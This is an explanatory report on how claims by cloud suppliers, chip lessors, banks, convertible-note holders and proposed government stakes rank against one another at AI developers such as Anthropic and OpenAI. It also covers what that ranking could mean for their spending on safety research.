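# First claims on AI developers' revenue and compute, and what they do to safety spending

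## Claims, seniority and safety spending: the basic ideas

AI developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI train large AI models and sell access to them. This takes enormous numbers of specialised chips, many of which developers rent or lease under multi-year contracts. According to Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026), Anthropic alone had $900.9 billion of long-term purchase commitments and leases when it filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026. Developers also owe money to lenders, and governments have proposed taking a share of what they earn. The order of payment hardly matters while a developer can pay everyone. When money runs short, it determines who loses money, and work to keep AI systems from doing harm may lose funding.

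Any party that asks for a first claim on an AI developer's revenue or compute should be asked who would lose if it got one, and what would happen to the safety budget. Answering these questions requires some terms from finance and bankruptcy law.

### Claims and shares

A claim is a right to be paid by a company, whether or not the payment is due yet. US bankruptcy law defines claims very broadly. The statutory definition, which the Department of Justice's *Claims In Bankruptcy* reproduces, includes rights to payment that are contingent, disputed or "unliquidated", meaning that the sum has not yet been fixed. Someone who has sued an AI developer for damages but not yet won therefore holds a claim, as does a cloud company whose invoice for last month's service is due next month. In Johnson v. Home State Bank (1991), summarised by Justia, the US Supreme Court held that a bank still had a claim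 when all it had left was a mortgage on Johnson's property, because an earlier bankruptcy had ended his personal liability for the loan. By the same reasoning, a lender that can recover its loan only from a developer's chips, and not from its other assets, also holds a claim.

Seniority is the order in which claims are paid, senior before junior. A creditor usually gets ahead of others by taking collateral, which is named property that the creditor can have sold if the borrower does not pay. A claim backed by collateral is secured, and all other claims are unsecured. But secured debt ranks ahead of unsecured debt only "to the extent of the value of the collateral", in the words of the law firm Shearman & Sterling. Suppose a developer owes a lender $200 million and the pledged chips sell for $120 million. The lender collects the $120 million ahead of the unsecured creditors, but normally ranks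 equally with them for the other $80 million.

That gap could be large for chips, because their value as collateral is much less steady than a house's. Stefan Hepp points out in Chicago Booth's *How Worried Should We Be About AI Debt?* that faster chips displace older ones every two or three years, and that nobody yet knows what a used chip is worth.

The law gives some claims priority even though no collateral backs them. In the United States, these priority claims include certain taxes and a limited amount of unpaid wages. Ordinary unsecured claims, such as suppliers' invoices, most corporate bonds and court-awarded damages to accident victims, rank below them. Junior claims rank lower still, usually because their holders agreed to that in return for more interest. According to Shearman & Sterling, the typical agreement requires junior creditors to hand over whatever they receive in a bankruptcy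 until the senior creditors are paid in full.

Unlike creditors, shareholders cannot demand a fixed sum by a set date, and a company that pays no dividend is not in default. Shareholders own whatever remains after every creditor has been paid, which may be nothing or a fortune. Some investments can change from debt to shares. Convertible notes are loans that investors can swap for shares, so their holders rank as creditors until the swap and behind all creditors afterwards. Anthropic has issued a great many of these notes. According to the Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026), the rising value of these notes and similar instruments accounted for $72.4 billion of the company's reported loss in the first half of 2026.

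### Which company owes the money

A large business is normally a parent company and its subsidiaries, each with its own creditors. A subsidiary's lenders have a claim on its assets ahead of the parent's creditors, even though no loan agreement sets this order, because the parent is only the subsidiary's shareholder and shareholders are paid last. Finance lawyers call this structural subordination.

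Wall Street Prep's *Structural Subordination* gives the example of a subsidiary that has assets worth $600,000 and has issued $400,000 of notes. Its parent has issued another $400,000 of notes and owns nothing except the subsidiary. If the group fails, the subsidiary's noteholders are paid in full. The remaining $200,000 goes to the parent, whose noteholders get 50 cents on the dollar. If one company had issued all the notes on equal terms, every noteholder would have received 75 cents on the dollar. Labelling the parent's notes "senior" or the subsidiary's notes "subordinated" would not change these payouts.

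Lenders who see this problem coming can ask the subsidiary to guarantee the parent's debt, which, as Shearman & Sterling explains, gives them a claim on the subsidiary equal to that of its other unsecured creditors. They can also choose their borrower more carefully. According to the Association of Corporate Treasurers' *Structural subordination*, lenders usually lend to a group company that holds material assets, or to a parent whose subsidiaries' assets are subject to other lenders' claims of less than 15% of the group's debt. But lawyers quoted in IFLR's *Holdco/opco interpretation drives sub debt confusion* worried that some asset managers were buying large amounts of debt issued by banks' parent companies because it looked senior, without noticing that every creditor of the bank itself ranked ahead of them.

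For an AI developer, then, it matters which company owns the chips, the models and the customer contracts. Sometimes the owner is outside the developer's corporate group. In June 2026 the asset managers Apollo and Blackstone set up a company to raise $35 billion of debt, buy chips and lease them to Anthropic. According to Chicago Booth, Apollo's financing arm owns that company, and Anthropic's lease payments service its debt. If the payments stop, the chips are sold to repay the investors who funded them, and the chipmaker Broadcom has promised to cover a shortfall. Anthropic's other creditors have no claim on the sale proceeds because Anthropic never owned the chips.

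### When the order matters

"Comes first" can refer to any of three situations, and the same creditor can be first in one and last in another.

The most common case is a solvent company paying its monthly bills. No court ranks the claims, so priority depends on when each payment falls due and what happens if the company misses it. Shearman & Sterling uses the term "temporal subordination" for a version of this, in which debt that falls due earlier is in effect senior because the money to repay it leaves the company before later lenders are paid. An unsecured cloud supplier with a monthly invoice is therefore ahead, for the time being, of a bondholder whose bond matures in 2033.

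When a company defaults, its creditors are paid according to their legal ranking, and due dates matter much less. A cloud supplier that was paid on time every month must now wait with the other unsecured creditors for its unpaid invoices, behind any lender that took collateral.

A developer also needs access to computers, which money does not always secure. Anthropic's prospectus says the company has "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment", with more customer demand than its machines can serve, as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). In those conditions, a supplier's power to withhold machines can matter more than its place in the repayment order in a bankruptcy. The developer has good reason to stay on good terms with such a supplier, even one that might recover little of an unpaid bill. SpaceX, for example,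 rents Anthropic capacity in two data-centre clusters for $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, but either side can cancel, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*.

Amazon and Google have both invested in Anthropic and both sell it computing power, the Hindustan Times reports. As shareholders they would come last in a bankruptcy, but they are also suppliers that send regular bills and run machines Anthropic needs to earn any revenue. Where Amazon ranks therefore depends on which of its interests, and which of the situations, one means.

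### What counts as safety spending

Safety spending is the money, staff and compute that a developer uses to find, prevent or contain harm from AI systems, plus the revenue it gives up when it delays a release for that purpose. The staff include researchers who study why models misbehave and engineers who build safeguards. Safety spending also covers evaluations, which are tests for dangerous abilities or conduct that the developer runs itself or pays outsiders to run. It covers security too, which means preventing theft of the models and keeping them inside the systems where the developer tests them.

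Compute deserves more attention because a safety team can't do much without it, even if its salaries are funded. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a developer that divides all its compute among customers, capability research (the work of making models more powerful) and safety research. In the starting case, which is hypothetical and not based on measurements at any company, customers get 45%, capability research 50% and safety research 5%. Any increase in safety's share has to come from the other two. Taking compute from customers reduces their service now without changing when new models arrive, while taking it from capability research delays those models. A creditor who depends on this month's revenue would presumably object more to cutting customers' compute, since it earns the money used to pay the creditor.

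Delay is the part of safety spending that accounts show least clearly, because they don't record lost sales. OpenAI held back a new model in late September 2026 after poor results in safety evaluations, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that it had delayed training a powerful model over security concerns, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). Such decisions can cost more than a research team's annual pay. Anthropic tells investors that it needs a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases to stay competitive, as quoted in The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*.

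Nobody outside the companies can add these parts up. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic's draft prospectus did not disclose how much the company had spent on safety research. It also cites a blog post in which Anthropic said safety accounted for 6% of its AI research and development compute in a sample week in July. That figure covers only one week and leaves out salaries, security and delay. It also depends on which work counts as safety research. Gan notes that safety research is hard to tell apart from capability research and can itself advance capability.

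### Why a safety budget is easy to cut

A developer normally owes its safety budget to no one. It owes staff wages for work they have already done and owes an outside evaluator for tests already carried out, but managers can cancel next quarter's research programme without defaulting on anything. Even a public promise may not change that. Gan recounts that in 2023 OpenAI pledged 20% of the compute it had secured to date, spread over four years, to work on controlling superintelligent AI. Such a pledge does not ordinarily give anyone a right to payment, so a company that falls short of it has broken its word but has not defaulted on a debt.

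Under a take-or-pay contract, the buyer owes a minimum sum whether or not it uses the service. For example, a developer might take in $100 million a month and owe $60 million to a cloud supplier on take-or-pay terms and $10 million on leased chips. It spends another $25 million on product staff and running costs and $5 million on safety. If revenue falls by 15%, to $85 million, and the company has no savings, it still pays the supplier and the lessor their $70 million in full and does not default. But that leaves only $15 million for the $30 million it planned to spend on everything else. Safety loses half its budget if the managers cut that spending evenly, and can lose all of its budget if they protect the products that bring in revenue.

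That example depends heavily on its assumption about savings. Anthropic held $112.4 billion in cash and equivalents and $19.3 billion in short-term investments at the end of June 2026, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* by the blogger Zvi. A company with that much money can get through a bad quarter without cutting its safety team, if its managers want to. Safety spending comes under real pressure when the cash runs out, or when managers start saving it for creditors they expect to have trouble paying.

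### How much research there is

Little published work treats creditor ranking and AI safety together. The closest is probably *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), which argues that a sudden liability of about $20 billion would probably have bankrupted most AI start-ups at the time and left victims only partly compensated. This is the judgment-proof problem, in which a company with too little to pay for the harm it may cause has too little reason to prevent it. The paper's figures are out of date for Anthropic, which it valued at around $60 billion and which now holds more than twice that in cash and short-term investments. The reasoning still applies to any developer whose debts and potential damages exceed its assets.

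Other work covers only part of the subject. Gan models a developer, its customers and a regulator. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models how much a model provider and the firms that build on its model each choose to invest in safety. It assumes that only those firms bear the cost of accidents. Hepp's stress test for Chicago Booth estimates that a severe fall in the market could cost AI lenders $60 billion to $140 billion. He traces the losses to private-credit funds and the pension plans and endowments that invest in them, but does not discuss developers' safety budgets. *Efficient Bankruptcy Bargaining Power and AI Innovation* finds that when a change in the bankruptcy system shifted bargaining power from creditors to debtors, moderately distressed firms hired more AI workers and produced more AI-related patents. That is some reason to think that creditors' power affects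 what a company invests in, though patents are very different from safety work.

Morgan Lewis' *Bankruptcy Issues Raised by Generative AI* (2026) reports virtually no bankruptcy cases about AI assets. The recent failure of Builder.ai gives little guidance, because the case was mostly about alleged fraud and exaggerated claims about the technology. Assessing a first claim on an AI developer therefore mostly means applying general finance and bankruptcy law to a new kind of company. This is fairly safe for ranking claims, since the main rules do not depend on what the debtor sells, although the law firm expects real disputes over what an AI company owns and can transfer. There is little direct evidence of the effect on safety spending, so an estimate has to rely on theory and on what happened in other industries.

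## What cloud providers, chip lenders and investors are owed

Ranking a new claim on an AI developer requires knowing what the developer already owes, so the first step is to list its contracts. Five things matter about each contract: which company in the group owes the money, whether that company can cancel, whether the amount is fixed or varies with revenue, what property secures the claim, and whether anyone else has promised to pay.

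Most of the information on what Anthropic owes comes from its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which a company must file before it sells shares to the US public. The filing became public on October 26 with many blanks. According to the National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026), the entire table of contractual obligations was blank until the company filled it in on November 2. Reporters who wanted a total in October had to add one up themselves, and they included different contracts.

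A developer's filing may not list every creditor, so it helps to read what its suppliers publish. Cape Fear Advisors found a twenty-year lease of a Kentucky data-centre campus in a filing by the landlord, TeraWulf. Cape Fear also found Anthropic's deal with the chip-rental company CoreWeave, reportedly worth $6.8 billion, in a CoreWeave press release but in none of its securities filings. OpenAI is harder to study because it has filed for a share sale only confidentially, so outsiders depend on its announcements and the press.

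### OpenAI's revenue share with Microsoft

Microsoft, a major shareholder in OpenAI and its main cloud supplier, also receives a percentage of OpenAI's revenue. Under the October 2025 terms, OpenAI had to keep paying until an expert panel confirmed that it had built artificial general intelligence, which OpenAI defines roughly as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. Nobody could say when that would happen or, therefore, how much Microsoft's claim was worth.

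The two companies dropped this condition in April 2026. OpenAI (2026) announced in *The next phase of the Microsoft OpenAI partnership* that it would keep paying Microsoft the same share of its revenue through 2030, however far its technology advanced, with a cap on the total. The announcement doesn't give the percentage or the cap, but press reports put them at 20% and $38 billion.

If both reports are right, OpenAI will reach the $38 billion cap after earning $190 billion in revenue subject to the 20% share. If counting began with the announcement in late April 2026, that revenue would have to average about $41 billion a year through 2030 for OpenAI to reach the cap before the agreement ends. At a lower average, the payments would stop when the agreement ends. At $80 billion a year, OpenAI would finish paying in under two and a half years.

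These dates could be well off, because the companies have not published the details of the cap. Payments that OpenAI made before April 2026 may count towards it. If $8 billion of earlier payments did, only $30 billion would remain, and OpenAI would reach the cap after another $150 billion of shared revenue. The April agreement also lets OpenAI sell all its products through any cloud provider, and it is unclear whether OpenAI shares revenue from sales through Microsoft's rivals. If a quarter of OpenAI's revenue were not shared and no earlier payments counted, total revenue would have to reach about $253 billion before the payments stopped.

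OpenAI calculates Microsoft's revenue share before deducting any costs, so it owes the money even in a year when it makes a loss. With $40 billion of shared revenue and $50 billion of costs, it would still owe Microsoft $8 billion. But the announcement mentions no collateral, and without any, Microsoft would have no priority over OpenAI's other unsecured creditors in collecting overdue payments. The announcement also uses the name "OpenAI" throughout for a group of companies under a nonprofit foundation, and does not identify which of them owes the money.

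In a slump, a revenue share is easier to bear than a fixed bill of the same size. If OpenAI's shared revenue halves, the payment halves too. Most of what Anthropic owes its cloud suppliers does not fall with revenue.

### Anthropic's cloud contracts

Anthropic has a take-or-pay contract with Amazon's cloud business for at least $110 billion by April 2036, according to Mint's *Explained*. If Anthropic used only $90 billion of Amazon's services by then, it would still owe the remaining $20 billion. Anthropic can cancel only if Amazon commits a material breach (a serious violation of the contract). It has similar agreements with Google and Microsoft.

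The agreement with SpaceX looks larger than Amazon's but binds Anthropic much less. It could cost up to $120.5 billion by 2029, at about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity. But Tom's Hardware reports that either side can cancel on 90 days' notice once the initial periods end in January and March 2027. From then on, Anthropic can limit what it owes for future service to about three months' fees, or $9 billion, if it can manage without the machines.

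The table below uses the amounts and cancellation terms that Tom's Hardware collected from the October filing. TPUs are AI chips that Google designs with Broadcom.

| Supplier | Amount | Can Anthropic cancel? |
|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $114.5 billion | Only for Google's material breach |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | Only for Amazon's material breach |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | Only for Microsoft's material breach or undelivered capacity |
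| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | Yes, on 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
| Nscale | Up to $44.6 billion | Only in limited cases, such as missed delivery targets |
| Lambda | About $41.3 billion | Partly, if Lambda fails to secure a site in time; otherwise only for breach or missed delivery |
| **Cloud contracts** | **About $476 billion** | |
| Broadcom-related chip leases | About $161.2 billion | Only on default |
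| AMD | Over $20 billion expected | Only for AMD's material breach |
| TPU capacity for 2028–2031 | $125–150 billion (estimate) | Not stated |
| **All named deals** | **About $782–807 billion** | |

The first six rows account for the press figure of about $475 billion, and the full list accounts for the figure of about $800 billion. The Wall Street Journal, as quoted by Zvi, gave an earlier estimate of around $450 billion for cloud agreements in a draft of the prospectus. The contracts it named total about $338 billion. The estimate cannot include the Broadcom-related leases, because their $161.2 billion would bring that total to almost $500 billion.

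Reuters reported a fourth total, $518 billion, from a confidential draft in September. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout* lists its parts, which do not include Nscale or Lambda: $111.1 billion for Google, $110 billion for Amazon, $31.4 billion for Microsoft, $161.2 billion for the Broadcom-related leases, $84.5 billion for SpaceX's AI business and $20 billion for AMD. About 80% of the total, which is the share left after removing SpaceX and AMD, could not be cancelled or was payable regardless of use. Anthropic then enlarged its agreements with Microsoft and SpaceX before the October filing.

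Anthropic's own totals should now replace all of these figures. The company reported $895.4 billion of contractual obligations on November 2 and $900.9 billion on November 10. Both totals cover leases and purchases through 2045. The National Law Review gives two figures for the purchase commitments in the November 2 total, about $320 billion and $313.8 billion. With either figure, leases account for well over half of the total. Anthropic estimated that it might pay another $150 billion to $175 billion under agreements with no fixed dollar commitment, and left this out of the total.

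A company's ability to pay its bills depends more on when they fall due than on their total. According to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026), $70.7 billion of the $900.9 billion is due in the year to September 30, 2027. Anthropic can cover that. It had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and unused bank credit at the end of September, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*, which summarises a Fortune article. It also expected to raise about $84.6 billion from its share sale and an accompanying private sale to business partners, based on the middle of its original price range. On November 18, it sold the shares at $83 each, above that range.

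Later years are less certain. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest deals with stated amounts will cost about $103 billion a year once suppliers have delivered the capacity. About $37 billion of that is for a SpaceX contract that Anthropic could cancel, which would leave about $66 billion a year. Anthropic's revenue was running at $81 billion a year at the end of October, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic prices blockbuster IPO at US$83 a share* (2026). That would cover the other four deals but leave little for salaries, other suppliers and safety work, so Anthropic needs to keep growing or raising money.

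Some of Anthropic's suppliers are cloud companies that also resell its models and take a cut of the sales. Mint reports that 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came through its relationships with Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The resellers' fees rise and fall with revenue, much like OpenAI's payments to Microsoft. A reseller that bills the customer keeps its cut and passes on the rest, so it does not have to wait for Anthropic to pay it. Tom's Hardware calculates that Anthropic kept 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after the cost of serving customers, but only 66 cents after partner fees and marketing. The accounts combine partner fees with marketing, so the fees alone may be much less than the 19-cent difference.

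### The $63 billion Broadcom financing

Anthropic's chip leases involve more companies than its cloud contracts do. In October 2026, Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley announced a $63 billion deal to buy Broadcom chips and networking equipment for Anthropic. A new company borrows the money, buys the equipment and leases it to Anthropic, as in the $35 billion deal that Apollo and Blackstone arranged in June.

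Two Anthropic subsidiaries signed five-year leases for the chips, and Anthropic guaranteed their rent, according to Observer. The guarantee lets the company that owns the chips demand unpaid rent from Anthropic even if the subsidiaries have no money.

Two groups of lenders are funding the purchase, and both hold the chips as collateral. The senior lenders provide about $43.5 billion, or 69% of the total, according to people quoted in the Khaleej Times' *Wall Street banks, Blackstone line up $63 billion* (2026). The junior lenders provide roughly $18 billion, half of it from Blackstone's funds.

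Broadcom, which sells the equipment, has also promised to cover some of the losses if Anthropic defaults. If the chips are then sold for less than 72.5% of what Anthropic still owes on the lease, Broadcom pays the difference. For example, if Anthropic owes $100 and the chips sell for $60, Broadcom pays $12.50, the difference between $60 and $72.50.

The next table shows how the result changes with the sale price. For simplicity, it assumes that the lenders are owed the same $100 ($72.50 senior and $27.50 junior) and that nobody recovers anything from Anthropic's parent company.

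| Chips sell for | Broadcom pays | Senior lenders receive | Junior lenders receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40 | $32.50 | $72.50 | $0 |
| $60 | $12.50 | $72.50 | $0 |
| $80 | $0 | $72.50 | $7.50 |
| $100 | $0 | $72.50 | $27.50 |

The junior lenders can lose everything even when the chips sell for more than half of what Anthropic owed. The senior lenders lose nothing at any of these prices as long as Broadcom can pay. Below $72.50, a higher sale price helps only Broadcom, because each extra dollar from the buyer reduces what Broadcom owes by a dollar.

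Broadcom estimates that it could owe as much as $43 billion once all the equipment is in place, an amount that then falls as Anthropic pays rent. Broadcom can also take over the lease or, under certain conditions, sell the equipment back to the original seller at a fixed price. Its similar promise for the $35 billion deal covers up to $29 billion. The two maximums total $72 billion, though they may not occur at the same time. The Khaleej Times reports that the rating agency Moody's considers Broadcom one of the strongest large technology companies but warned that several such deals in a short period would increase the risk.

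The new company owes the $63 billion to its lenders, and Anthropic owes rent to the new company. Observer notes that the October deal transferred part of an existing obligation and left Anthropic's total rent unchanged, at about $161.2 billion before interest. Listing the loan among Anthropic's debts alongside the rent would count much of the same money twice.

Broadcom's guarantee does not cancel Anthropic's debt either. A guarantor that pays a debt can usually seek repayment from the company that defaulted, so Broadcom might replace the lenders as a creditor of Anthropic. Whether it could, and how much unpaid rent the parent would owe, depends on the contracts and on how bankruptcy law treats leases.

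SpaceX has also borrowed to buy Nvidia chips and related equipment. On November 20, Apollo and Goldman Sachs said strong investor demand had let them increase the financing to about $44 billion, according to Observer. Lenders may find those chips easier to lease to another customer. Andrew Giudici of the rating agency KBRA says TPUs are riskier to lease again than Nvidia's chips because fewer customers can use them, according to UA.News. SpaceX also has investment-grade ratings, meaning that rating agencies consider it fairly unlikely to default, whereas the three main agencies had published no rating for Anthropic by late October.

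Nvidia has reportedly discussed guaranteeing debt for OpenAI. Lenders have no right to payment from Nvidia unless it signs a guarantee, so a list of OpenAI's guarantors should leave it out until then. If Nvidia does sign, the list should record the amount guaranteed and whether the guarantee applies to the whole debt or, like Broadcom's, only to what is still owed after the chips are sold.

### What lenders charge for a lower rank

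Lenders who accept a lower rank want more interest, so interest rates roughly indicate how much rank is worth. The $35 billion financing for Anthropic's chips is a useful example because one company issued all the debt to buy the same equipment. According to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute*, one group of senior notes pays 1 percentage point more than US government bonds, another pays 5.75%, and the junior notes pay 8.5%.

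The junior notes pay 2.75 points more than the second senior group, partly because they rank lower for repayment and partly because Broadcom, a very strong company, backs only the senior notes. Nobody can tell from the rates how much of the gap comes from each. The same problem affects the $63 billion deal, in which Blackstone's funds receive more than 10% on junior debt that Broadcom does not guarantee.

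CoreWeave has borrowed both against its chips and without collateral, and it pays a lower rate on its chip-backed loan than investors demand on its unsecured bonds. The gap between the two rates overstates the value of a claim on the chips, because the money to repay the loan comes from a contract with Meta, which is much less likely to default than CoreWeave. Lenders would charge less for a loan that depends on Meta's payments even if the chips were worth nothing.

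Collateral does not always bring a lower interest rate. To build its Hyperion data centre in Louisiana, Meta set up a joint venture with the investment firm Blue Owl. The venture's bonds paid 6.58%, compared with 5.5% on a similar Meta bond, according to Mint's *Three AI megadeals are breaking new ground on Wall Street*. Meta's rent repays the venture's bonds. If Meta left, a sale of the building would repay them, and Meta has promised to cover any shortfall. Investors may have wanted the extra 1.08 percentage points because the deal was complex, or because Meta can leave the lease every four years.

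None of these comparisons gives a reliable price for moving one creditor ahead of another. A cleaner test would compare two debts that have the same borrower, due date and guarantor and differ only in ranking.

### Bank credit and convertible notes

Anthropic's banks have a secured claim on the company itself. In September 2026, a group led by Morgan Stanley gave it a five-year credit line of $15 billion, which it can draw and repay as needed. The banks received guarantees and collateral, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic mum on investment grade as it warns of more debt* (2026). As is common, they must give these up if the borrower's credit improves enough, in this case if at least two of the three main rating agencies rate Anthropic investment grade. Until then, the banks' claim to any money Anthropic has drawn ranks ahead of the claims of unsecured suppliers, up to the value of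 the collateral.

Suppliers also lend to Anthropic. At the end of June it owed Amazon $6.2 billion in convertible notes and had the option to borrow up to $77 billion more through such notes. UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* breaks down the $77 billion by lender: $42 billion from Broadcom, $20 billion from Google and $15 billion from Amazon.

Anthropic can issue the Broadcom notes only to cover eligible quarterly lease payments. If it covers a $1 billion payment this way, it spends no cash on that payment that quarter, but it owes Broadcom $1 billion plus 9% interest, or $90 million a year. If Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions, the rate rises to 13%, and the notes may convert into shares at 85% of the market price. At that price, $1 billion of notes converts into shares worth about $1.18 billion, at existing shareholders' expense. Borrowing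 this way would free cash for other uses, including safety work, but would increase what Anthropic owes later.

Business Standard's *Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 bn to lease its chips* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic put cash into a restricted account for Broadcom's benefit, and may have to add more. Anthropic cannot spend that money on its staff or other suppliers. Anthropic also warned that some defaults could make a large part of its lease payments due at once and limit its use of the Broadcom notes to pay them. The full $42 billion may therefore not be available to Anthropic in a bad year.

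Anthropic's reported losses are a poor guide to what it owes on notes like these. The losses include a charge for the notes' rising value, which had grown to about $94.3 billion for the first nine months of 2026, but Observer describes that charge as non-cash. If investors take shares, Anthropic gives up part of its future profits but pays no cash.

### Shareholders and liquidation preferences

Investors in private companies often buy preferred shares with a liquidation preference, a right to get their money back before ordinary shareholders receive anything if the company is sold or wound up. If investors put in $10 billion on these terms and $12 billion remains after creditors are paid, they can take $10 billion, leaving $2 billion for other shareholders. If only $8 billion remains, they take all of it. Creditors such as Anthropic's landlords or OpenAI's cloud suppliers are still paid before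 these investors.

Preferred shares normally become ordinary shares when a company lists on a stock exchange, and they then lose their preference. The cover of Anthropic's October filing describes two classes of shares with economic rights. The public buys Class A, and Class N goes mainly to business partners. Class N normally carries no vote and has terms for converting into Class A, but the two classes' rights are otherwise the same. After the listing, a partner holding Class N shares therefore ranks equally with someone who bought shares on the exchange. OpenAI has not listed, so any liquidation preferences its investors negotiated could still determine how shareholders divide what is left after creditors are paid.

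## What governments have proposed to take, and where it would rank

A government that took shares in OpenAI would be paid last, along with the other shareholders, after the cloud providers, chip lessors and banks. Most of the public claims that politicians and companies discussed in 2026 would rank the same way. A few would bring the state money much sooner because they take a different legal form.

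### Forms of public claim

The table sets out what usually happens under US law. A contract or statute can change many of the entries.

| Form | When the state gets money | Rank in a bankruptcy | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common shares | When the company pays a dividend or the state sells | Last | Votes, unless the shares are non-voting |
| Preferred shares | As above, though the dividend often has a fixed rate | After all creditors, before common shares | Often few votes, sometimes vetoes |
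| Royalty on revenue | Every quarter or year, even when the company makes a loss | Unpaid sums are normally unsecured claims | None, beyond a right to check the accounts |
| Tax | On dates in the tax law; a tax on profits needs a profit | Certain taxes come before ordinary unsecured claims | No votes |
| Loan | On the dates in the loan agreement, with interest | Secured up to the value of any collateral, otherwise unsecured | Conditions in the agreement |
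| Guarantee | Possibly a fee; repayment only after the state has paid the lender | Usually the rank of the lender it paid | Conditions in the agreement |

The differences are clearest when a developer loses money. If it has $40 billion of revenue and $50 billion of costs, a government that owns 5% of the shares will probably get no dividend, and a tax on profits will raise nothing. A 5% royalty on revenue will still raise $2 billion because, like Microsoft's revenue share, it is due in full whether or not the developer makes a profit.

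A royalty loses much of this advantage if the developer goes bankrupt before paying. Suppose the developer owes unsecured creditors $80 billion, including $2 billion in royalties to the state, and has $60 billion left to pay them. Each creditor gets 75 cents on the dollar, so the state collects $1.5 billion, and its shares are worthless.

A guarantee can leave the state in a worse position than it has on paper. If the state guarantees a $10 billion loan to a developer and the lender recovers $6 billion by selling the collateral, the state pays the other $4 billion. It can then try to recover that sum from the developer, but with no collateral left, it is in practice an unsecured creditor.

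The US government has used several of these forms at once. CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* describes a deal in which the Defense Department would buy $400 million of convertible preferred stock in the magnet producer MP Materials and get a ten-year warrant, which is a right to buy shares later at a set price. The Energy Department let the mining company Lithium Americas postpone loan payments in exchange for warrants over 5% of its shares. Those warrants could make the government a shareholder as well as a lender, and shareholders rank below lenders. At U.S. Steel, the government has a "golden share", which lets it veto some corporate decisions but gives it no place in the payment order.

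The figure of 41 deals comes from the Cato Institute, a think tank that opposes them. Its *President Trump's Equity Deals and the Senate Defense Bill* reports that 22 had only been announced, 15 had closed and four had partly closed. Even after a deal closes, the government may hold only a warrant to buy shares. Ranking a government "stake" therefore requires knowing whether the government has the shares yet.

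### Proposals for stakes in AI developers

In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was floating a plan for leading AI companies to give 5% of their equity to US sovereign funds (cited in Moon, 2026, *OpenAI Reportedly Wants All AI Companies To Give The US Government*). OpenAI has since sought a valuation of $1.4 trillion (CoinGape, *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*). At that valuation, 5% of OpenAI would be worth $70 billion on paper. The government would get cash only by selling shares or receiving dividends, while Microsoft would keep collecting its revenue share. It is unclear from these reports what class of shares the government would get or whether they would carry votes.

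In June, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed taking far more, through a 50% levy on AI companies payable to the government in shares, according to Zuckerman in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* The levy resembles a tax until the company pays it. After that, the government is a shareholder and would rank last with the others if the company failed, even though the payment was called a levy.

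The size of the stake would depend on how the law counted the shares. If a company with 100 shares issued 50 new ones to the government, the government would own a third of the company. To give the government half, the company would have to issue 100. Each existing shareholder's stake would then fall by half, but the company would still owe its creditors the same amount.

Owning half of a company does not necessarily bring control of it. Zinner (2026) explains in *Anthropic After the IPO* that Anthropic's founders hold a single share with 50.1% of the general vote, while all the ordinary voting shares together hold the other 49.9%. That vote elects only three of the seven directors. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, elects the other four. To run Anthropic, a government would need special voting rights or a law that overrode this arrangement,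 however many ordinary shares it owned.

President Trump's remarks are too vague to rank with confidence. In June he said the government might take stakes in leading AI companies and named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026). When TIME later asked him about stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, he answered "I might", CoinGape reports. He gave no amount, price or class of shares. A source had told Reuters in July that Anthropic had not discussed government ownership with the administration.

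In April 2026, OpenAI itself proposed a "Public Wealth Fund" with a stake in economic growth from AI across many companies. The fund could invest in several kinds of assets and pay the returns directly to people, including those who own no investments, Boston 25 News reports. Citizens would have a claim on the fund, if the law gave them one, and the fund would have claims on the companies it invested in. If it bought shares, it would rank last at each company, and if it bought bonds, it would rank as a creditor. A fund with small holdings in many companies would lose little if one developer failed, which is an advantage over a government whose only holding is 5% of OpenAI.

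### Intel and the chip-export payments

Trump has pointed to the government's stake in Intel as a model. In August 2025, the government agreed to provide up to $8.9 billion for about 9.9% of the chipmaker. According to CoinGape, it received common stock and no board seat. Its claim therefore ranks last, and it has less influence within the company than an investor with a board seat would. A similar stake in OpenAI would put the public in the same position.

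A January 2026 licensing rule gives the US government part of the proceeds from sales of certain AI chips to China, according to Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’*, which estimates the share at 15–20%. Trump had announced a different rate, 25%, in December 2025 for sales of Nvidia's H200 chip, so any calculation should start from the rate in the licence itself. On $10 billion of sales, the government would get $1.5 billion at 15% and $2.5 billion at 25%.

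The export licence makes the government's claim stronger than an ordinary royalty. Nvidia cannot lawfully export the covered chips without a licence, so it has to pay if it wants to keep selling them. While the company is in business, the government is close to first in line for money from those sales, even without collateral. In a bankruptcy, the government could still refuse new licences, but the rank of any overdue payment might depend on whether a court called it a tax, a fee or a contract debt. Some taxes rank ahead of ordinary debts, but the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which gives the government a reason to avoid calling the payment a tax.

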